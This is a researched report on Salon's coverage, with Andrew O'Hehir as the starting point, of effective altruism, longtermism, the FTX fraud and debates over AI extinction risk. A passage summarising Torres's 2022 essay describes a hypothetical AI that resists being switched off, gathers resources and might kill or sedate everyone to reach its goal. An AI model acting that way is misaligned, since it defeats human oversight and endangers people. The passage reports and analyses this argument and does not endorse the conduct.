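# Andrew O'Hehir and Salon on longtermism, effective altruism and the Silicon Valley elite

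## Who Andrew O'Hehir is, and the ideas in dispute

Andrew O'Hehir is a journalist and critic who joined Salon, an American news and culture website with liberal politics, in 1997. In the 2020s Salon gave a platform to critics of effective altruism and longtermism, two connected ideas. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Philosophers at Oxford did much to develop both, and wealthy people in the technology industry funded them. One of these funders was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The critics think these ideas are too convenient for the people who fund them.

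O'Hehir came to Salon from print. According to Salon's biography of him, he was an editor at the music magazine SPIN and the founding editor of SF Weekly, a San Francisco newspaper, in the early 1990s. At Salon he spent many years as a film critic and arts reporter, and later wrote a column on international relations. He held a senior position there, but his exact rank is unclear because two undated versions of the biography give different titles, executive editor and acting editor in chief. Neither title is current. On 5 November 2026 Salon (2026) announced that it was ceasing publication after 31 years, and Lindsay (2026), in *Salon, Pioneering Digital News Website, Shutters After 31 Years*, named Joseph Neese as the outgoing editor-in-chief. Anthony (2026) reported in *Online magazine Salon, an early staple of internet discourse* that Salon did not immediately say what would happen to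 its archive.

Searches found no columns by O'Hehir on effective altruism, longtermism, Bankman-Fried, the investor Peter Thiel, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman or AI. He may have written some, since his author listing at Salon ran to at least 25 pages. The only relevant title that certainly carries his byline is "Elon's dubious British bromance", which Salon's topic page on Elon Musk lists without a date. The picture above it pairs Musk with Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, the English far-right activist who calls himself Tommy Robinson. The title and picture suggest a piece about Musk's politics, with no obvious bearing on philanthropy or the far future.

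Writers other than O'Hehir made the Salon arguments relevant to this report. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, once a longtermist, attacked longtermism in Salon in 2022. Troy Farah, the site's news editor, wrote about fear of AI in *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) and *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026). There is no evidence that O'Hehir commissioned these pieces, edited them or agreed with them.

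### Effective altruism and earning to give

The philosopher William MacAskill, who founded effective altruism with his colleague Toby Ord, defined it in two parts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). The first is using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. The second is acting on the findings. MacAskill tentatively understands "the good" as wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally.

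This definition isn't tied to any particular cause. It would favour malaria nets, vaccines or asteroid detection depending on the calculations, and the movement's priorities did shift. The philosopher Crary (2023) criticises the movement in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, but she describes its early years without hostility. She writes that effective altruists first concentrated on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms, and that longtermism grew out of that programme. Someone who ranks charities by lives saved per dollar has a reason to move the money if they become convinced that nearly all the lives there will ever be lie in the future.

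Earning to give means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. MacAskill's case for it depended on who would otherwise do each job. If a graduate chooses a bank over an aid charity, the charity hires the next applicant, who is probably almost as good. Whoever would otherwise have taken the bank job probably wouldn't have given away half the salary, as the graduate does. On these assumptions the graduate does more good at the bank, where one donor's income might pay for several charity workers. The argument is weaker if the bank's work does serious harm, or if the charity can't find anyone nearly as good.

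Bankman-Fried became the best-known example. *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, introduced him as a man who had made billions trading crypto in order to give most of it away. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about him, he had started earning to give in 2012. The same review traces the movement to Giving What We Can, an organisation that began in 2009. Its members pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income, whatever their job, but the review wrongly describes them as agreeing to earn to give. MacAskill wrote in 2015 that only a small proportion of people should earn to give over the long term.

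### Longtermism and existential risk

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill bases longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives better.

The first premise is that distance in time is morally like distance in space. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a trail and a child steps on it, the injury is as bad in a hundred years as it would be next week. Few critics object to this. The second premise is that the future could contain an enormous number of people. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years. If each lived about a century, that would make 10^16 lives, or ten million billion. The third premise, that people today can affect the far future, is the hardest to establish, because most of what anyone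 does now will have no traceable effect on the year 3000. Longtermists answer that a few events would, most clearly extinction, because it is irreversible.

Longtermists are therefore interested in existential risk, a term that Bostrom coined in 2002. It covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The word "potential" matters because Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest level of control over nature that is physically possible. A reader could care very much about extinction and still see nothing terrible in a peaceful agricultural civilisation that lasts a million years.

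Torres made this point in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), arguing that longtermism goes far beyond concern for future generations and treats fulfilling humanity's potential as more important than anything else. The essay also noted that Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had given large sums to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, argued that Torres had misrepresented the view.

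Part of this quarrel arises because "longtermism" names two doctrines. MacAskill's book defends the modest one, that the long-term future is *a* key priority among others. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, defends the more demanding claim that in the most important decisions facing people today, the options that are near-best overall are those near-best for the far future. A 2019 draft of the paper suggested that one could often ignore, in the first instance, an action's effects over the next hundred or even thousand years. The later version dropped that sentence, but critics still quote it. They are right that a serious philosopher can't write it by accident, though it would be a mistake to attribute it to everyone who accepts the three premises.

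### The arithmetic of 10^58 lives

The calculation that critics attack most often starts from a much larger number than the one above. In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom estimated that a civilisation which spread through the reachable universe and ran human minds on computers could create at least 10^58 lives. Now suppose that some project lowers the probability of extinction by one part in 10^50. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so the project is worth

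10^58 × 10^−50 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million. A rival project that would certainly save a million people alive today is worth 10^6 lives, and loses by a factor of a hundred. Yet one part in 10^50 is roughly the chance of picking out one chosen atom, at random, from all the atoms in the Earth. Anyone who follows the sum must let a million people die for the sake of a change in probability that no instrument could ever detect.

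The multiplication is correct, so any mistake has to be in what went into it.

The calculation treats 10^58 lives as the result of survival, but the claim behind that number is only that so many lives are *possible*. If there is only a 1% chance that a surviving humanity would ever create so many, the project's value drops to a million lives, the same as its rival's. With Bostrom's Earthbound figure of 10^16 in place of 10^58, the project is worth 10^−34 of a life. The conclusion therefore depends on a guess about computers and distant galaxies.

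The sum also counts people who never come into existence as losses on a par with people who die, which does not follow from longtermism's first premise. One can believe that future people's suffering will matter as much as ours if they exist, and still deny that it is a wrong or a misfortune for anyone if they don't. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. On these views, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, and the 10^58 figure is irrelevant. Greaves and MacAskill reply that part of their case still holds, because one can also improve the lives of whoever does come to exist.

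Then there is the question of what happens after the danger has passed. David Thorstad, a philosopher critical of longtermism, examined this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose that each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1−*r*) + *v*(1−*r*)² + … = *v*(1−*r*)/*r*.

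If *r* is one in six, this comes to five centuries' worth of value. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to six. The gain is *v*, the value of one century, for any constant *r*, because the later centuries are as dangerous as before. To get anywhere near 10^58, a longtermist also has to assume that risk will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Some longtermists do believe this, but it is a substantial prediction that doesn't appear in the simple sum.

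Longtermists disagree about whether to follow expected-value calculations when the probabilities are this small. Philosophers call the willingness to do so fanaticism, which is a technical term here and not an insult. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom applies such reasoning to the 10^16 figure and concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. He was almost certainly aware of the difficulty, because he had already written *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man who strictly follows expected value to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. Hayden Wilkinson argued outright for fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), because he thought the alternatives were worse. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure, and list the worry about fanaticism among the weakest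 points in their own case.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), showed that ignoring tiny probabilities creates problems of its own. Imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does each one after it, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the person holds a ticket for an enormously long life, with less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any of it. Anyone who finds this outcome absurd must either refuse one of the trades, giving up a tenfold gain to avoid a very slight extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement, and both are hard to accept. The paradox doesn't vindicate the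 10^58 calculation, but it makes the calculation hard to dismiss as a beginner's mistake.

MacAskill and Ord mostly avoid the problem by denying that the relevant probabilities are tiny. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. That figure is a judgment and may be far too high. But if the danger is anywhere near that size, and people can reduce it, the case for doing so doesn't depend on counting future people across the galaxies. About eight billion people are alive now, so cutting the risk of their extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million of them in expectation.

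## Whether these ideas serve the rich, and what the FTX collapse shows

In 2022, effective altruism got most of its money from a handful of people. According to Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022), donors had committed $46 billion to the movement's causes, but most of that seemed to be pledges from a few billionaires. The largest donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, with his wife Cari Tuna, and Bankman-Fried with his colleagues at FTX.

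Critics concluded that tech billionaires who fund or praise effective altruism and longtermism get a justification for their wealth and power in return. They argue that these ideas make it look like a duty to acquire a fortune and to decide personally where it goes.

### How a fortune becomes a duty

People who earn to give have no natural point at which they have made enough money. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life with malaria nets costs roughly $5,000. At that rate, a donor with $1 million could save 200 people, and a donor with $1 billion could save 200,000 if the charities could absorb the money. A second billion would be worth nearly as much to this donor as the first, whereas a selfish person would value it much less.

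*Tales from the Thrifts*, an essay about crypto and the savings-and-loan crooks who came before it, complains that effective altruists apply moral claims to everything except systems of political economy. That seems broadly fair. They ask how a billionaire should use their money far more often than they ask whether anyone should be a billionaire. MacAskill's definition allows both questions. A campaign for a wealth tax would qualify if it did the most good per dollar, but its chances are much harder to estimate than the price of a bed net, so people who rely on estimates will tend to fund bed nets instead.

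Longtermism also changes which problems look urgent. Tallinn said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario. Torres considered two explanations for this view in Current Affairs. One was that the very rich may expect to buy their way out of a disaster. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had reported that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires owned some "apocalypse insurance", such as a bunker. But Torres thought the deeper reason was longtermism. In that view, a catastrophe that kills a hundred million people but leaves civilisation able to recover is a small setback compared with a future of trillions of lives.

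*The Effective Altruism Fig Leaf Never Truly Covered the Shame Underneath* (2022), on the legal blog Dorf on Law, makes a harsher version of this criticism. It says that maximising happiness over quadrillions of years is "all but designed to greenwash today's billionaires' ill-gotten loot". This is wrong about the idea's origin, because the philosopher Derek Parfit made the core argument about extinction in 1984, before there were any internet billionaires. The idea may still have become popular later because it suited the rich.

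A doctrine that tells the rich to give their money away can still serve them, because donors can keep control of what the money does. In 2022 a political committee that Bankman-Fried funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a longtermist, in a Democratic congressional primary in Oregon. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reports that few locals had heard of Flynn and that one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". His platform prioritised economic growth and preparing for pandemics, while the leading candidate talked about worker protections and gun laws. Flynn lost. Pandemic preparedness is a good cause, and the campaign bought Bankman-Fried no luxuries, but his money let him influence what Oregon voters saw on television while he lived in the Bahamas.

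### Whether billionaires need the justification

In August 2022 Musk recommended MacAskill's book as "a close match for my philosophy". Endorsements like this bothered the political communication scholar David Karpf. In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, he wrote that he didn't mind longtermism as a thought experiment, but it had become a social movement remarkably popular with rich technologists, and he wanted to know who was promoting it.

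Musk praised the philosophy, but his later conduct suggests that it had little influence on him. In February 2025, while working for the Trump administration, he boasted of feeding the US Agency for International Development "into the wood chipper". The agency paid for malaria and HIV programmes of the kind that effective altruists have long ranked among their top priorities.

Musk's fortune also does not seem to have depended on longtermism's reputation, which the FTX collapse badly damaged. In November 2023, a year after FTX failed, Rushkoff put the fortune at $231 billion in *‘We will coup whoever we want!’*. By June 2026 it was above $1.3 trillion, according to Salon's *Elon Musk and the trillionaire class test democracy’s limits* (2026).

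In 1889 Carnegie published an essay, now known as *The Gospel of Wealth*, in which he argued that a rich man should treat his surplus as a trust fund and administer it for the poor, because he would do it better than they could. Rich people therefore had a moral defence of private fortunes long before longtermism. So the charge is plausible if it means that billionaires like these ideas and help to spread them, but much less plausible if it means that the ideas sustain their wealth. Neither version bears on whether the ideas are true, since a belief can be both convenient and correct.

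### Torres on marketing

Torres made the case in two Salon essays before FTX failed. The first, in August 2022, attacked longtermism as toxic. *Selling "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022), published in September, argued that its promoters use public relations to hide how strange their commitments are. Most of the evidence came from the Effective Altruism Forum, where members of the movement discuss how to present themselves.

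The best example is the word "longtermism", which has a modest and a demanding sense. In a 2019 post, MacAskill wrote that the demanding view, that people should be *most* concerned about the long run, was probably right. He first proposed defining the word that way but settled on a modest definition, partly because it appealed to the public and to decision-makers. Torres concluded that MacAskill had chosen it essentially for marketing reasons.

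The quotations support part of this. MacAskill did consider the word's appeal, and his popular book presents a milder doctrine than the one he finds most convincing. But Torres leaves out a reason that MacAskill gave in the same post. MacAskill wrote that environmentalists claim the environment is important, not that it is always the most important thing. The only movements he could think of that put one thing above all others were fascist or totalitarian, and he didn't want to imitate them. This may not have been his main motive, but a fair account would have included it.

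Effective altruists often complain that Torres quotes selectively, and the complaint is again justified in the case of a forum post about whether longtermists should invest their money or spend it on winning converts. The post suggested that increasing the share of people with longtermist values might be about as important as increasing the share of the world's wealth that longtermists control. Torres presented control of the world's wealth as the movement's ultimate aim, but one person's conditional argument about when to spend is weak evidence for that.

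Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper allowed for 10^45 digital people (conscious minds that run on computers) in the Milky Way, but *What We Owe the Future* mentions digital minds only as workers who might keep research going. When a Reddit user asked about this, MacAskill replied that he had wanted to discuss the topic but had run out of space. Torres guessed that he really feared it would sound "too crazy-weird", the Reddit user's phrase. Torres may well be right, but MacAskill called the topic really important in a public forum and linked to a paper about it, so he was not keeping it secret. Torres has shown that MacAskill puts the palatable material first, as most authors of popular books do.

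The essay is weakest on Ord's one-in-six estimate. Torres wrote that Ord "basically just pulled it out of a hat", choosing odds high enough to attract funding but not so high as to cause despair. The evidence given for this motive is that the number would have served it. Ord's total comes from separate estimates for each danger, of which the largest is one in ten for AI. These are guesses too, but he would have had to rig them to reach a memorable total. Earlier writers gave higher estimates when there was no such movement to fund. In 2002, for example, Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the risk below 25%.

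Torres's most serious evidence concerns pressure on critics rather than branding. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, and the political scientist Luke Kemp wrote a paper criticising the field in 2021. Cremer reported that some senior scholars tried to stop its publication and said privately that she and Kemp could lose funding from effective altruist sources if they criticised central figures. If she is right, the donors' money had narrowed what scholars felt able to say, even without anyone lying or planning a publicity campaign.

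### The FTX case

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who cared about animal welfare. MacAskill suggested earning to give. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary. He then founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. By January 2022, investors valued FTX at $32 billion.

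The next month he launched the FTX Future Fund, which aimed to give at least $100 million that year to projects for the long-term future. MacAskill advised it. By September the fund had committed about $160 million, and Crary lists where more than a fifth of this went: $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised, and about $7 million in fellowships, prizes and similar awards at these and other bodies with which he had ties.

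FTX was supposed to hold its customers' deposits for them, but the Washington Post reports that it had kept deposits inside Alameda since 2019. Alameda borrowed heavily and put much of the money into assets it couldn't sell quickly, including shares in SpaceX and the AI company Anthropic. When Alameda couldn't repay its lenders from its own funds, it used FTX customers' deposits. By late June 2022, roughly $8 billion of customers' money was effectively tied up in Alameda's trades and Bankman-Fried's investments.

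The news site CoinDesk reported on 2 November 2022 that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Within days customers were trying to withdraw billions, and FTX stopped paying them on 8 November. MacAskill and the Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December. On 2 November 2023 a New York jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. His lawyers asked a federal appeals court for a new trial, and the court heard their arguments in November 2025.

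The bankruptcy administrators recovered enough to offer most customers more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX failed, though many would have had more if they had kept their crypto. At the sentencing, Kaplan gave Bankman-Fried no credit for the prospect of repayment, saying that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins doesn't get a discount on his sentence.

Some Salon columnists blamed things other than philosophy. In *Is America's infatuation with billionaires finally coming to an end?* (25 November 2022), Amanda Marcotte blamed the American belief that anyone very rich must be brilliant. She grouped Bankman-Fried with Musk, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. Holmes dressed like Steve Jobs, Bankman-Fried made it known that he slept at the office, and investors took both as signs of genius. Marcotte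 never mentions effective altruism. In *Why in the hell did we need cryptocurrency* (2022), Lucian Truscott blamed crypto and was not surprised that "money that isn't money, at a bank that isn't a bank" had gone badly.

These explanations account for cases that the philosophical one doesn't. The venture capital firm Sequoia invested in FTX to make a profit and lost more than $200 million, and Holmes raised hundreds of millions without any theory about the far future. But neither column explains why Bankman-Fried took such enormous risks when he was already a billionaire. Torres returned to Salon that November to connect the collapse with longtermism, and the connection looks most convincing in Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk.

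### Whether the ethics led to the fraud

The law professor Michael Dorf argued that Bankman-Fried's fraud followed from his ethics. The philosopher Leif Wenar (2024) called him "the perfect prophet of EA" and rejected the founders' view that he had strayed from the movement's principles. *SBF* (2022), in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called him a scammer who "used high ideals to mask low motives".

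These accounts don't fit together well. If Bankman-Fried sincerely believed that he should take any gamble with a positive expected value, his ethics may help to explain his crimes. If he was only pretending to hold these ideals, they explain why people trusted him, but greed or vanity has to explain the crimes. His own statements support both accounts. Days after the bankruptcy, he agreed in messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. He later said he had meant corporate image-making, not his charitable aims.

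A conversation recorded before FTX collapsed is part of the evidence that Bankman-Fried was sincere. On his podcast in March 2022, Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, an imaginary game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said yes, after some caveats. When Cowen objected that he would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that he might end up with something enormously valuable.

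Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a player who always maximises expected value never stops. After ten rounds,

expected value = 1.02^10 ≈ 1.22 times the stake,

chance of having anything left = 0.51^10 ≈ 0.12%.

About one player in 840 finishes with 1,024 times the stake, and the other 839 lose everything. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for making money grow over many bets, a gambler would risk only 2% of their money in each round. Bankman-Fried explained on Twitter in 2020 why he would bet much more than Kelly recommends. He planned to give the money away, and he reasoned that a donor's second billion does almost as much good as the first.

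That step really does come from earning to give, and it removes the ordinary reason for a rich person to be careful. It doesn't get anyone as far as fraud. In Cowen's game a loser ends up with zero, whereas Bankman-Fried was staking money that belonged to other people. Suppose that losing also causes harm to others worth *h* times the stake. One round is then worth

0.51 × 2 − 0.49*h* = 1.02 − 0.49*h*.

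Not playing is worth 1, so the bet is a mistake whenever *h* is above about 0.04. Harm equal to a twentieth of the stake is enough to rule it out, even for someone who cares only about expected value. When FTX failed, its customers lost access to billions of dollars, and effective altruism lost one of its biggest donors and much of its reputation.

So MacAskill could fairly say that Bankman-Fried had betrayed the movement's principles. *What We Owe the Future*, which came out three months before the collapse, warns that naive calculations in favour of doing harm for a good end are almost never correct in practice. But "almost never" allows exceptions, and the person who decides whether one applies may be the one who wants the money. At the trial, Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried did not think rules against lying and stealing could be justified within utilitarianism,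 the view that the right action is whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. Her testimony should be treated with caution because she had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, but it is consistent with what Bankman-Fried told Cowen when he was not facing a sentence himself.

The economist John Quiggin replied that a bad advocate does not refute an idea. That is clearly right as a point about whether the idea is true. A donation for malaria nets saves as many lives as it did before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the thousands of people who have pledged a tenth of their income have not turned to fraud. But his reply doesn't fully answer whether it is wise to teach ambitious young people that more money is always better and risk hardly matters. One case can't settle that, but Ellison and Nishad Singh, another executive who pleaded guilty, were also effective altruists,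 so the fraud wasn't only a product of Bankman-Fried's eccentricity.

Wenar wrote that the philosophers captured the billionaires, "who in turn captured the philosophers", and there is some evidence for the second claim. Time reported in March 2023 that, beginning in 2018, former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned leading effective altruists, including MacAskill, that he was dishonest and reckless with money. The movement's main umbrella charity commissioned an inquiry by a law firm, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. But in March 2022, some four years after the first warnings, MacAskill wrote to Musk suggesting that Musk and Bankman-Fried might buy Twitter together. When Musk asked whether he would vouch for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

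## Whether talk of AI catastrophe belongs to the same ideology

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it. Twelve days later, in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) told Salon's readers to be wary of such statements, arguing that the main impetus for them came from a worldview Torres calls TESCREALism. O'Hehir does not appear to have used the term.

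### The seven ideologies

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's critical essay in the magazine Asterisk, defines each one. Transhumanists want technology to enhance human beings, for instance by letting them live indefinitely. Extropians want to settle space and to create or become many kinds of posthuman mind, and Brennan treats cosmism as nearly the same thing. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Rationalists belong to a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better.

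Gebru and Torres made their full case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They argue that these ideologies grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the bundle explains why so many researchers want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a program that looks for tumours in X-rays because they know what it is supposed to do, but nobody can test the safety of a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to stick to defined tasks.

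Transhumanism does have a link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent because talented people had fewer children, though he thought other developments would make this irrelevant long before it happened. The link is much weaker for effective altruism, whose donors have spent a great deal on keeping poor children in Africa alive. In any case, an idea's origins are poor evidence against it. The eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, for example, developed much of modern statistics.

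The claim about AGI has better support. Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. So people who worried about superhuman AI helped create the companies that are now building it. But this explains the start of the race better than its continuation. Microsoft and its shareholders can want a share of a very large market without holding any theory about the cosmos, and Brennan points out that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

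### Opponents with the same label

Brennan's main objection is that the label covers people who want opposite things. Gebru and Torres apply it to both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built with current knowledge would wipe out humanity, and he wants to pause research indefinitely. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will have blood on their hands.

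Brennan does see some use in the concept. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to decide the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Outsiders may need those shared assumptions pointed out, just as Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Brennan thinks Torres is wrong to write as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts them all, since an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

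In the Jacobin article *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) placed Thiel and Musk among those who hold a worldview in which digital posthumans replace human beings.

Yet the physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. Thiel is hostile to effective altruists. *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about his views, quotes him as saying that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great philanthropist, "as an effective altruist". He means this literally. He fears a stagnant world government that promises safety, and he regards AI as the only promising way to avoid stagnation. The term TESCREAL describes the assumptions behind this Silicon Valley dispute fairly well, but it doesn't identify which side a person takes.

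Brennan's essay has its own weakness in concluding that Torres's criticism comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". Much of the essay explains how many people would die without modern technology. Torres did write about slowing or completely halting innovation, but Brennan admits that Torres may have overstated the point, and someone who loves technology could still find the acronym accurate.

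### What "extinction" means

In a 2023 essay, Torres says that believers in the bundle mean something unusual by "human extinction", though not that AI is harmless. Torres distinguishes three cases. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. In final extinction, it dies out and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it leaves successors that lack something essential, such as consciousness. Torres argues that believers care only about final and normative extinction, and would call it progress if conscious machines replaced us and filled the galaxy.

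Some people have said almost exactly this. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace humanity within a hundred years, welcomed this, and offered advice on speeding it up. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller offered a speculative argument for engineering our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could have the planet's resources. In the much milder passage that Torres quotes, Ord wrote that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander its potential. A person can hope that their descendants will choose to change and still care whether everyone dies.

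The distinction also matters less for AI risk than Torres suggests. In the standard example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone to use their atoms. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, and its successor would have no goal except making paperclips. Torres and Bostrom would both want to prevent this, for partly different reasons. They would disagree about what should happen if AI goes well. Torres is right that few people who read the 22-word statement would have guessed how strange some of the signatories' hopes were.

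### Torres's own fear of AI

Torres had been warning about AI for years. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, criticised the sceptic Michael Shermer for dismissing the danger. In August 2022, the same month Salon published its first attack on longtermism, it also published *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* (Torres, 2022), in which Torres answered that it might.

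The argument is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards, and a reason to acquire resources, since they usually help. If someone told it to bring about world peace, it might kill everybody, because there are no wars without people. If they forbade that, it might put everyone in suspended animation instead. Each new restriction leaves other loopholes, and Torres doubts that anyone could list them all. People couldn't rely on switching the machine off either, because if it thought a million times faster than a human, one minute for us would be about two years for it.

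This is close to the case that Bostrom made in *Superintelligence*. Torres even used a form of the expected-value reasoning that critics of longtermism dislike, arguing that a low probability of total annihilation still makes for a "sky-high risk". But Torres's essay is about people and other creatures that live on Earth, and its argument doesn't depend on trillions of digital minds. Torres proposed a protest movement modelled on Extinction Rebellion and leaned towards halting all research aimed at AGI.

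So Torres and Yudkowsky, who disagree about nearly everything else, both want to stop the same research. That is good evidence that fear of AI catastrophe doesn't depend on the TESCREAL worldview, even though people who held that worldview did the most to develop and popularise it. Brennan similarly argues that whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI could kill everyone within 30 years, regardless of what they believe about future generations.

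By August 2023 Torres sounded more sceptical. A Salon essay that month compared AI with the excitement over radioactivity in the early twentieth century. A passage that Caetano (2023) posted the next day, evidently from this essay, predicts that trying to reach AGI with ever-larger language models will be "a giant nothingburger". The forecast concerns one technical route, so it doesn't contradict the fear of superintelligence, but it now looks poor. Three years later, language models could break into real organisations' computer systems.

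The comparison with radioactivity is also less reassuring than it looks. As the passage says, people ignored the dangers of everyday products such as luminous radium paint while they talked about grander things. But some of that talk was right. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, and the United States dropped two on Japan in 1945.

### Advertising, distraction and danger

Critics often fail to distinguish between the claims that AI alarm advertises the product, that it distracts from present harms, and that the danger is unreal. But alarm can advertise a product that is in fact dangerous, as when a carmaker boasts about the frightening speed of cars that can kill people.

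Salon's writers in 2026 mostly stopped short of calling the danger unreal. In September, Farah complained that the manifestos of AI executives were "steeped in marketing", but he also wrote that nobody knows whether AI will become an agent of mass destruction. In *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, Galbraith (2026) asked whether the companies that warn of a risk should have to deal with it. The headline of Farah's June interview with Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of technology monopolies, calls AI doomerism misplaced. The introduction's argument is about money and power: AI's dominance isn't inevitable, and the technology will outlast the financial bubble around it. The internet outlasted the dot-com crash of 2000, and investors would similarly learn a lot about prices from an AI crash but very little about what the machines can do.

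The advertising claim is appealing because a product that might end the world must be powerful, and investors pay for powerful products. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. The Irish Times' *AI is already a focus of endless delusion* (2025) makes the advertising point about talk of imminent AGI, but adds that its promoters clearly believe it too. Sincerity and self-interest often go together, so a warning can be profitable without being a lie.

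The industry didn't invent the idea of AI catastrophe either. Alan Turing said in 1951, when there were no AI products to sell, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely reports a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Most of the researchers invited didn't reply, and those who were worried may have been more likely to, but few respondents had a chatbot company to promote. Lovely also quotes Altman, months before he co-founded OpenAI, saying that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. This suggests that Altman was afraid of AI before he had a product to sell.

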